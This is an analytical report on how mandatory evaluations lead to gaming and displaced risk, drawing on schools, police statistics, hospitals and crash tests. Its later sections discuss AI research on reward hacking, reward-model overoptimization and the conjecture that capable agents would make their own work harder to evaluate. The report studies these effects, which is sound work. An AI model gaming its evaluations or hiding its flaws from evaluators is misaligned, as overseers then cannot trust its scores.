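# Do Mandatory Evaluations Cause Gaming and Move Risk Out of Sight?

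## What a mandatory evaluation measures and how it can go wrong

An evaluation-based mandate is a legal or regulatory duty that an organisation fulfils by doing well on a test, an indicator or an audit. Governments have long placed such duties on schools, hospitals, car makers, factories and banks, and several recent laws extend them to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models. The duties are meant to reduce some harm. The people being measured may reduce it, or they may improve only the result. The harm may also move to where nobody measures it.

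In an early case around 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, hired private contractors to give extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The schools paid the contractors according to how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, the contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. The American psychologist Donald Campbell used the episode as one of his main examples in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The arrangement was a contract rather than a law, but it had nearly all the parts of a mandate.

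### The chain from risk to consequence

A mandate starts from an underlying risk, the harm that lawmakers want to reduce. The rule attaches consequences to a target measure, which is a score, rate or finding that stands for that harm. A pass mark separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. An assessor, such as an examiner, auditor or inspector, carries out the measurement, and a consequence follows, such as a licence, a payment or a fine. In Texarkana, the risk was that children would leave school having learned too little, and the measure was their gain on one test. The consequence was the contractor's fee, which rose with the gain, so the contract needed no single pass mark. A law on AI might start from the risk that a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator would test the model against a threshold, and the developer would get permission to release it if it passed.

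A mandatory evaluation can fail at the first step if lawmakers pick the wrong risk, and then even perfect compliance helps nobody. More often the problem is the measure, which covers only part of what matters. Campbell (2011), a reprint of the 1976 paper, gives the example of Soviet factories. Total value, total weight and number of items were all useful summaries of a factory's output until planners made them official goals. Factories could then meet the goals by changing what they made, without falsifying any figures. Those with a monetary goal made a single product to avoid stopping work for retooling. Those with a weight goal made their heaviest item, which in a nail factory meant the largest nails. When the goal was number of items, nail factories made the smallest nails.

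A pass mark adds another difficulty, because a result that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one. English emergency departments once had to see patients within four hours of admitting them. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, from the Independent Social Research Foundation, summarises the finding by researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances until managers were sure of meeting that target.

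An evaluation is vulnerable wherever the people it measures also keep the records. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Campbell drew on fieldwork by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who described officers leaving citizens' complaints unrecorded, or recording them only after solving the case. Outsiders could hardly check, because there was no independent record of the complaints.

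Attaching consequences to a measure can also distort the work being measured. Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, which improved the police's clearance rate. He believed that many of these confessions were false. In an employment office that rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the placements may all have been genuine, but staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the clients who most needed help.

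### The statements by Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Three short statements have shaped most later discussion of these failures, and writers often quote them as though they were one law. The earliest widely known one comes from monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at a conference in Sydney in 1975, deals with the difficulties that followed a 1971 change in British policy. The Bank of England had found a stable statistical relation between the quantity of money, national income and interest rates, and had treated it as one reason to drop direct limits on bank lending. Banks then competed for deposits by offering higher interest, and the broad money stock grew much faster than the old relation implied.

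Other countries had similar trouble. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online copy of his later account, Goodhart recalls that each central bank tended to target the definition of money whose relation to incomes had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions the banks had chosen. He therefore remarked that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers lean on it to control the economy. He meant it as a humorous aside, and says he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

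The pattern he noticed suggests that people react to the target, but some of it could arise even if nobody did. If a central bank picks the series that has looked most stable, some of that stability will have been luck that does not carry over into later years. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986) cites stronger evidence, a study by Andersen covering a range of developed economies. In each country, the targeted definition of money related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones. The paper presents this as a sign that people respond to targeting. The comparison reduces the doubt but does not remove it, because central banks did not choose their targets at random.

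Campbell was writing about social statistics such as crime rates and test scores. He held that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these two laws. The first is that the number becomes less trustworthy, and the second is that the activity it measures gets worse, as when a police force trades lighter sentences for confessions.

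The best-known and shortest wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the growing audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It leaves out Goodhart's qualification that regularities "tend to" collapse and Campbell's that the pressure grows with use. Strathern's claim is about the quality of the measure, which can decline while the outcome improves. A hospital's waiting-time figures may become less reliable in the same years that its patients actually wait less.

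Neither Goodhart nor Campbell showed that every target fails. Campbell claimed his laws held "at least" for the American scene and called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". He also named indicators that seemed fairly resistant to distortion, including the census and the cost-of-living index, and urged researchers to find out why. His comparison of voting and census figures in Chicago suggests one reason. People widely trusted the census figures but distrusted the voting figures, even though the vote had elaborate precautions and the census had few. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. This reason does not explain the cost-of-living index as well, because the index was already a recognised tool for making decisions.

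### Improvement, gaming and displacement

Real improvement means that the underlying risk falls and the target measure records the fall. Gaming means improving the target measure without a matching reduction in the risk, as the Texarkana contractors did with their test. Displacement is a rise in risk, caused by the mandate, at a place, time, organisation or kind of behaviour that the target measure does not cover. According to ISRF's summary, managers at the hospitals Bevan and Hood describe did both. They gamed the measure by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds, and they displaced the waiting onto other patients by cancelling scheduled operations elsewhere during the measurement period.

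One mandate can produce all of these effects at once, so the useful question is what they add up to. Let *M* be the true risk in the area that the mandate measures, *U* the risk everywhere else, and *R* the total. Then

Δ*R* = Δ*M* + Δ*U*,

where Δ stands for the change that the mandate causes. *M* is the actual harm in the measured area, which may differ from the harm on record.

Suppose an industry has 100 serious injuries a year, 60 in large plants and 40 at small subcontractors. A new law requires the large plants, but not the subcontractors, to pass a safety inspection. Suppose also, for now, that nothing would have changed without the law.

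| Serious injuries a year | Before the law | Dangerous work moves out | Safer methods spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plants (measured) | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Subcontractors (unmeasured) | 40 | 65 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 105 | 75 |

Injuries at the inspected plants fall by 20 in both cases. If the plants achieve this by handing their most dangerous jobs to subcontractors with worse equipment, the same work injures more people than before. Injuries at the subcontractors rise by 25, so the total rises by 5. If the subcontractors instead copy the plants' new machine guards, their injuries fall by 5 and the total falls by 25. An inspector who looks only at the large plants cannot tell which of these happened.

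Displacement makes a mandate harmful overall only when risk rises more outside the mandate's coverage than it falls inside. If injuries at the subcontractors had risen by 12, the law would have lost 60% of its gain but still prevented 8 injuries a year. An argument about displacement therefore has to estimate both changes, not just show that some risk moved.

Supervisors can game the evaluation by falsifying injury records. If they log 10 of the 40 remaining injuries in the large plants as ordinary sick leave, the official count drops from 60 to 30 while the true number drops from 60 to 40. A third of the reported improvement is then false, but the rest is real, so the falsified entries don't justify rejecting the whole result.

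The sum needs a common unit. Injuries of similar severity are easy to add, but a small chance of a catastrophe and a daily nuisance are much harder to combine. In such cases, the sign of Δ*R* can depend on the weights the analyst assigns.

### What evidence can decide the question

A score may rise because the risk has fallen or because people have learned to pass. It might also have risen anyway, or the baseline may have been misleading. The rise alone rarely shows which explanation is right. Campbell reports rumours that some American compensatory education programmes, which gave disadvantaged children extra schooling, ran the first test in a way that kept scores low so that the later gain would look larger. Others were said to admit only the pupils with the lowest first scores. Very low scores are usually due in part to bad luck, so these pupils would tend to do better on a second test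 even without any teaching.

A comparison group helps estimate what would have happened without the mandate. In the invented industry, total injuries fell from 100 to 75 when safer methods spread. If injuries in a similar industry in a neighbouring state without the law fell from 100 to 80 over the same years, the law accounts for 5 of the 25 fewer injuries. In the other case, the total rose to 105. If the neighbouring industry's total rose from 100 to 115 because business was booming, the law prevented 10 injuries even though the count went up. But the comparison fails if companies respond to the law by sending dangerous work to the neighbouring state, because this adds injuries to the comparison group and makes the law look more effective than it is.

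Random assignment gives the cleanest comparison, but governments seldom choose at random who must obey a law. For programmes that admit people strictly by a score, Campbell recommended comparing those just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should otherwise be much alike. A similar comparison is possible for laws that apply only above a certain size or output, provided that organisations have not arranged to stay just below the threshold. Even good designs become less reliable as participants drop out. In a New Jersey experiment with a negative income tax, which gave cash payments to poor households, 25.3% of the control group dropped out within three years, compared with far fewer in the best-paid group. Campbell judged such differences large enough to create apparent effects where none existed.

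Officials do not always want their reforms compared with similar cases. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, observed that administrators gain control over what people say about a reform when no comparable case exists, and that vague results soften the criticism if the reform fails. Goodhart noticed that regulators who have set a target may likewise tolerate manipulation they can see, so that they can claim success.

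An investigator also needs an audit measure, because a comparison group does not show whether the numbers themselves are sound. An audit measure is an independent measure of the same risk, with no reward or penalty attached. Score inflation is the part of a gain on the target measure that does not appear on the audit measure. In the invented plants, hospital records could be the audit measure, since they would show the 10 injuries that supervisors had logged as sick leave. In American schooling, according to *Self-monitoring assessments* (2010), researchers have most often used the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test that covers a broad range of material and that teachers rarely prepare pupils for. An audit measure detects displacement only if it extends beyond the area the mandate covers. Hospital records from the large plants alone, for example, would still miss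 the injuries at the subcontractors.

Audit measures have faults too. People may try less hard on a test that carries no consequences, and two tests of the same subject never cover exactly the same material. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* tests a proposal by Koretz and Beguin to place audit items inside the high-stakes test itself. Its three trials, in school mathematics, checked whether such items could detect score inflation that researchers had already documented. The items worked as expected in many of the comparisons, despite biases that made inflation harder to detect.

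Finding score inflation does not show what caused it either. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a dissenting review of American state test data, found no evidence that high stakes inflate scores. It reports artificial gains on low-stakes tests, and more of them in states with traditionally weak results, whether or not those states ran a high-stakes programme. The claim is disputed, but the method is right, because a researcher cannot attribute inflation to a mandate without looking at places that had no mandate.

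Stories of cheating have the opposite weakness to rising scores. They show that gaming happened but give little indication of how much. The Texarkana contractors certainly taught to the test items, but we can't tell from that what else their pupils learned, or how children fared under contractors who taught honestly. Cheating also attracts more attention from investigators and reporters than a repaired machine does, so a collection of anecdotes will lean towards failure even where most of those under the mandate have reduced the risk.

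## How effort moves from untested to tested hazards

To pass a required test on one hazard, a company can spend more on safety overall or take people off a hazard that nobody tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this kind of choice in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure and reward output. One of their examples was the fear that teachers paid by test scores would neglect whatever the tests left out.

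### The multitask model

In the model, a principal wants work done on several tasks, and an agent decides how much effort to put into each. The principal could be an employer or, in this report, a regulator, and the agent could be a worker or a company. The principal cannot see effort directly. For some tasks she sees a signal equal to effort plus random error, and for others she sees nothing useful. She pays the agent a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of the signal.

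Suppose a company puts effort *a* into a tested hazard and *b* into an untested one. Let *p* be the reward per unit of measured result, standing for whatever the law attaches to the test. The cost *C* depends only on total effort. On average, leaving out the fixed sum, the company gains

*p* × *a* − *C*(*a* + *b*).

If the company moves one unit of effort from the untested hazard to the tested one, its reward rises by *p*, while its cost stays the same because its total effort hasn't changed. This holds however the company divides its effort, so if *p* is above zero, it keeps moving effort until the untested hazard gets none. If *p* is zero, the company doesn't care how it divides its effort and is willing to follow the regulator's wishes.

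Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like working up to a point, so they do some work without extra pay. Under a fixed wage, a worker therefore puts in a moderate amount of effort, which the principal can direct. A reward increases total effort, but all of it goes to the measured task. They prove that the fixed wage is better when the unmeasured task is essential, meaning the job is worth nothing without it. In their example, a bonus for finishing a house renovation on time would draw the builder away from courtesy and attention to detail, which the owner can't measure. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

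This argument for weak incentives holds only if the agent has its own reason to do the unmeasured work, such as a company's worry about lawsuits or its reputation. If the company would ignore the untested hazard anyway, weakening the test does not make anyone safer.

Competition between tasks can also be partial. Let *k* be the amount by which effort on the untested hazard falls when effort on the tested one rises by one unit. If a unit of effort prevents harm worth *v* on the tested hazard and *u* on the untested one, then the extra unit is really worth *v* − *k* × *u*. The company adds effort to the tested hazard until the last unit costs it *p*. It has already set its effort on the untested hazard at the point where slightly more or less costs it nothing. For a company that doesn't mind risk, the best reward is therefore

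*p* = *v* − *k* × *u*.

With *v* = 10, *u* = 12 and *k* = 0.5, the best reward is 4, rather than the 10 that the tested hazard alone would justify. With *k* = 1 it is −2, so any positive reward does harm. But if work on the tested hazard makes work on the untested hazard easier, *k* is negative, and at *k* = −0.5 the best reward is 16. If the company dislikes risk and the test is noisy, the best reward is closer to zero, because a larger reward or penalty exposes the company to more luck in the results.

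A modest pass mark limits the damage because companies gain nothing from exceeding it and are free to spend the rest of their effort elsewhere. Besides weaker incentive pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the first worker does not draw effort away from the other tasks. They also suggest that an employer can restrict activities that compete for the worker's time.

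The evidence they cite comes from how firms write contracts. Anderson and Schmittlein found that firms in the electronic components industry tended to employ their own sales staff where they thought individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. These patterns fit the model, but they don't measure how much work anyone neglected.

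### Baker's measure of distortion

A badly chosen measure can waste effort even when tasks do not compete for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a 1992 model by the economist George Baker in which the employer's measure only partly reflects what the worker's effort is worth. The worker therefore puts effort in the wrong places, and the employer does best to weaken the incentive. The distortion is smaller when the work that raises the measure most is also the work that serves the goal most.

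As a simple example, suppose a unit of effort on hazard A reduces true harm by 1 and raises the score by 3, while a unit on hazard B reduces harm by 3 and raises the score by 1. Effort *e* on either hazard costs *e*²/2, regardless of the effort on the other. A company rewarded at rate *p* per point of score then puts 3*p* into A and *p* into B. Harm falls by 6*p* at a cost of 5*p*², so the best rate is 0.6 and the net benefit is 1.8. If the score responded to effort exactly as true harm does, the best rate would be 1 and the net benefit 5, so the poorly aligned score delivers only 36% of the possible benefit.

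The alignment can be written as the cosine of the angle between the two sets of responses. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated, and 0.6 here. It depends on how the score responds when the company acts, which past data may not reveal. For example, plants with tidy floors may have had fewer injuries because careful managers also maintained their machines. A law that rewarded tidy floors could lead plants to sweep more without reducing injuries.

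### When moving effort raises total harm

Suppose a company has ten units of effort to divide between two hazards, and each hazard causes harm equal to (10 − effort)², where effort is the number of units spent on that hazard. The company starts with five units on each, and then a regulator begins to test one of the hazards.

| | Effort on tested hazard | Effort on untested hazard | Tested harm | Untested harm | Total harm |
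|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Same effort, moved | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| More effort | 10 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

If the company only moves its effort, tested harm falls by 21 and untested harm rises by 39. If the mandate also makes it raise its total effort to 14 units, tested harm falls by 25 and untested harm rises by 11, so total harm falls by 14 and people are safer than before the test. The company still uses its effort badly, because an even split of the 14 units would have left total harm of 18.

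The extra effort doesn't need to be that large. If the company keeps 8 units on the tested hazard, total harm drops below 50 once total effort passes about 11.2. The result also depends on how the company divided its effort before the test. If it had put only 2 units into the tested hazard and 8 into the other, total harm would have started at 68, and a test that led it to split the same ten units equally would have reduced this to 50. A mandate aimed at a neglected hazard can therefore reduce total harm even if total effort stays the same.

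Work on one hazard may also reduce the other. Suppose each unit of work on the tested hazard reduces the untested one as much as half a unit of direct work would (a 50% spillover), perhaps because better training helps with both. Total harm is then 31.25 before the test and falls to 20 with the move to the 8 and 2 split. In this example, the move reduces total harm whenever the spillover is more than about 27%.

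Whether a mandate like this reduces total harm depends mainly on how much effort it adds and how much the work on the two hazards overlaps. It also depends on how harm changes with effort. Here, each unit of effort taken from a neglected hazard adds more harm than the one before. If every unit prevented the same harm on either hazard, moving effort between them would not change total harm.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

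A measure can stop tracking its goal for reasons other than neglect of an untested task. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional Goodhart comes from selecting on an imperfect measure of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall candidates tend to be better players, but the tallest will on average be less exceptional at basketball than in height. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, though it need not make selection harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the effect very weak when the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large real achievements, higher scores among the top scorers can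 go with worse results.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation that held in the normal range fails outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Anyone using its readings to predict storm damage would then underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example. Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that rates its answers. Better answers may tend to be longer because they contain more information, so the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Training the language model to raise that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

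Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. In the standard story, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the situation "supposed", so it works better as an illustration than as evidence. The Texarkana contractors who taught children the answers to test items are a documented case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this mechanism as unlikely in its own experiments, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough, and warns that its findings might not hold for sufficiently capable models.

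A company that shifts staff to the tested hazard fits best under adversarial Goodhart because its interests differ from the regulator's, even if it deceives no one. The remedy depends on the mechanism. Averaging over more measurements removes luck, but it doesn't stop a company from shifting staff to a hazard it knows the regulator will test, whereas choosing tests at random might. Several mechanisms often occur together, and the classification doesn't include figures on how common each one is.

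### Objectives that leave something out

AI researchers have proved theorems about the multitask problem for systems that pursue an incomplete objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The person gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps optimizing it as far as resources allow.

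They first prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. This alone may not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable.

Their main theorem shows that optimising any incomplete objective eventually does arbitrarily large harm if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or very undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result then holds whichever attributes the designer leaves out and however the system optimises. Without the first condition, the guarantee fails for some incomplete objectives.

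Their example is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values of 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards its objective, the total rises to 20 when all four equal 5, so a designer who checked early would see a real improvement. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total falls to about 14.

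Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some changes prevent the loss, given further assumptions about the shape of the person's preferences and the resource limit. If the system keeps every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the objective is a real gain. That is hard to do when nobody can list the omitted attributes. The designer can also revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case, the system sacrifices any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the best policy is to switch it off at once. But if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough between revisions, the designer can keep improving the outcome by naming the attributes that matter most at the time. Combining the two changes leads to the best possible outcome.

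A regulator could use the same approach by requiring that untested hazards get no worse and by revising its tests before companies have moved too much effort to the tested ones. The theorems don't establish that this would work with real companies, because they apply to a system that optimises a fixed objective without limit. A company that only needs to pass may stop optimising well before it reaches the harmful range.

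It is hard to know where that range begins. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot locate the turning point in advance and should therefore limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument relies on other researchers' theorems and on a judgement that the severe form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for such systems.

### Reward hacking under finite evaluation

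Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model directly to AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Their preprint starts from these assumptions:

- The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the work has.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
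- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide.
- When the agent uses several tools, pairs of tools create further dimensions of quality.

They also assume that the agent acts as if it were maximising a weighted mix of the evaluator's rewards and the designer's true values, with diminishing returns to effort on each dimension. The weight on the evaluator's rewards is λ, a number between 0 and 1.

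From the first four assumptions and this model of behaviour, they prove that the agent puts less effort into the dimensions outside the evaluation than it would under the ideal division of the same total effort. Because the model fixes total effort, it excludes the case in which an evaluation makes the agent work harder. In the worked example above, the split of 10 and 4 also puts too little effort outside the evaluation, but it still reduces total harm. The proposition therefore cannot show that a mandate does more harm than good.

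Wang and Huang use the result to define a distortion index for each dimension. The index is λ × (reward ÷ true value) + (1 − λ) for evaluated dimensions and 1 − λ for the others. They suggest that developers could calculate it before releasing a model. If an evaluation rewards pleasing the user too much, for example, the index would show a risk of flattery.

Their claim that any dimension rewarded above its true value gets too much effort is not always true. Suppose three dimensions matter equally, λ is 0.5, and the evaluation rewards the first at 1.2 times its true value, the second at 5 times, and the third not at all. If returns grow with the square root of effort, the first dimension gets about 12% of the effort instead of the ideal 33%, because the second dimension takes so much.

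Their other proposition concerns agents with many tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so if every pair creates one new dimension, there are at least 55 dimensions to evaluate. A hundred tools form 4,950 pairs, which gives at least 5,050 dimensions. Evaluators who cover five dimensions per tool would cover about 91% of the dimensions with ten tools and about 10% with a hundred. Wang and Huang prove that coverage approaches zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They conclude that distortion must grow too, but this step relies on a relation between coverage and distortion that their first proposition does not establish. Counting dimensions also gives trivial and dangerous ones equal weight.

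The preprint also conjectures that a sufficiently capable agent would start using some of its effort to make its work harder to evaluate, and that, over some range, greater capability could then leave the designer worse off. It offers a partial analysis of both conjectures but no complete proof. It reports no experiments, but it proposes giving the same model more tools and checking whether quality falls on dimensions that the evaluation does not cover.

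### The driver's side and the passenger's side

Car manufacturers added protection where crash tests measured it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers, rates vehicles and gives awards to the safest. No law requires good ratings, but manufacturers compete for them. In 2012, IIHS introduced a small-overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, as when a front corner strikes a tree. IIHS tested the driver's side because every car has a driver.

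Manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. To find out whether the passenger was as safe as the driver, IIHS crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side (*Small overlap gap*, 2016).

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | Main difference from the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Small, within normal test variation |
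| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structure, but the dummy's head slid between airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Small, within normal test variation |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

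Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit. Some of the difference could exist even if manufacturers had not responded to the test, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. This bracing would not easily explain the large differences in intrusion in the RAV4 and Rogue, whose two sides had visibly different structures. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thought their manufacturers had likely strengthened only the driver's side with different or thicker materials.

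Results from an older IIHS test support this explanation. In that moderate-overlap test, which uses 40% of the car's width, the RAV4 and CR-V would both have earned good ratings on the passenger's side. Countries where people drive on the left run the test on that side, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to protect both sides, but nobody else ran the small-overlap test. The RAV4 did well on the passenger's side in the moderate-overlap test and badly in the small-overlap test, which suggests that its weakness was specific to the crash that nobody tested on that side, although the comparison covers only two vehicles.

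The 2016 results show a gap between the two seats, but they don't show that passengers had become less safe since 2012, because IIHS had no earlier passenger-side results for these models. Its research chief, David Zuby, said the institute had encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if this let them improve more vehicles sooner. Drivers probably did benefit. According to IIHS's overview of its ratings (2025), drivers of vehicles with a good driver-side rating are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor one, though other differences between the vehicles may account for part of that. On this evidence, the test seems to have increased effort to protect drivers without an equal increase for many passengers, which is better than moving effort away from passengers.

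IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made an acceptable or good result a condition of its top award for 2018. In the first group, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to Auto Connected Car News' *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. None had a poor or marginal structure, though five gave inconsistent airbag protection. These were newer cars of a different type, so the rating alone did not produce the whole improvement from one in seven. Small SUVs tested later are a closer comparison, and Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven earned a good rating. Progress was uneven, and autoevolution quotes Zuby describing serious deficiencies in some midsize SUVs.

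Manufacturers seem to have started preparing before the official rating existed. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), said that many of the midsize cars had improved passenger airbags that appeared designed to do well in the new test and in another that the government was considering.

The next gap was in rear-seat protection. *IIHS Top Safety Pick Winners Protect Back Seat Riders in 2025* (Auto Connected Car News, 2025) notes that airbags and seat belts had improved mostly in the front row. IIHS added a rear-seat dummy to its moderate-overlap test in 2022, and for 2025 it required at least an acceptable result in the updated test for its basic award. It raised the requirement to a good result for 2026, according to *IIHS New Top Safety Pick + & Top Safety Pick Awards Requirements* (Auto Connected Car News, 2026).

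## What high-stakes tests did to schools

Schools offer the best evidence on how organisations respond to required evaluations, because many pupils take two tests of the same subject and only one has consequences. In the United States, the test without consequences is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the audit measure mentioned earlier. It tests about 1,750 pupils in 100 schools for each state, subject and grade, and reports results for states and some large urban districts but not for individual schools.

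Researchers usually express gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An average pupil who gains 0.2 standard deviations moves from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Suppose a state's scores rise by 0.3 standard deviations on its own test and by 0.1 on NAEP over the same years. If the two tests covered the same skills, the score inflation would be 0.2 standard deviations.

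If teachers spend more time on fractions because the state test includes them, pupils learn something real, even if few fractions appear on NAEP. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, therefore consider a simple comparison of state test and NAEP trends useful only when the two differ greatly. A more sensitive method is to find out which skills improved and compare them with what people take the scores to mean.

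### A district that changed its test

After 1986, a large, high-poverty urban district replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another. The district published each school's results, and people there regarded the tests as high-stakes. Four years later, Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991). The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, the national average for pupils tested in spring.

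| Mathematics | Score of the median school |
|---|---|
| Old test in 1986, when the district used it | 4.25 |
| New test in its first year, 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test again in 1990, for research only | 3.8 |

The district's own results showed a drop in 1987 and then a recovery. But on the old test, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The publisher had set the national averages for the two tests in different years. Adjusted for this difference, the median school's score was about six months lower on the old test than on the new one. Five of the 36 schools were at least a year lower.

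Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave other pupils a second version of the new test a few weeks after the official one. Their scores were within one academic month of the official results. Practice on the first version could have hidden some loss of effort, but lack of effort is unlikely to explain a six-month gap.

They also wrote an open-ended test of the same content and adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts. Pupils scored seven months lower on it in mathematics and three months lower in reading. The share of minority pupils had barely changed on average, so it does not explain the decline either.

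The reading results are less clear. Scores fell by eight months when the new test arrived and had recovered by only one month by 1990. In 1990, pupils also did worse on the old test than pupils had in 1986, but the median school did about equally well on both tests. This may be because the 1986 scores included gains from preparing for the old test, which pupils lost once teachers stopped preparing them for it.

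*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that defenders of the inflation hypothesis rely heavily on this one quasi-experiment, in an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The secrecy makes the study hard to repeat. Koretz and colleagues had promised anonymity because districts feared political damage, and one district withdrew weeks before testing for that reason. The study gives good evidence that mathematics scores overstated what pupils knew, but weaker evidence that the stakes were the cause, because it had no comparison district without high stakes.

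### Kentucky, Chicago and the states since 2009

Kentucky attached larger consequences to its state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Teachers in successful schools could earn bonuses, while other schools could face sanctions such as outside intervention (Education Week, 1998). *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that scores had risen in every subject area in elementary, middle and high schools.

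In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) then compared the gains with results on other tests. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but did not rise on NAEP. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains were roughly four times as large on KIRIS. Differences in content could explain part of a gap like this, but hardly all of it.

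Chicago began holding schools and pupils to account in 1996–97. It put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and staff could lose their jobs if results did not improve. Pupils in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics. Those who failed went to summer school, and those who failed again usually repeated the year. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) followed individual pupils' results on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, the test used for these decisions.

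By 2000, Chicago's mathematics scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils' backgrounds and earlier trends predicted, and reading scores about 0.2 higher. Scores in other large midwestern cities without a comparable policy stayed roughly flat. But Chicago's scores on the Illinois state test, which by then mattered less, continued to rise roughly as they had before the policy. The published version, Jacob (2005), limits this finding to younger pupils, and in the earlier version eighth-graders' state scores show some improvement from 1996.

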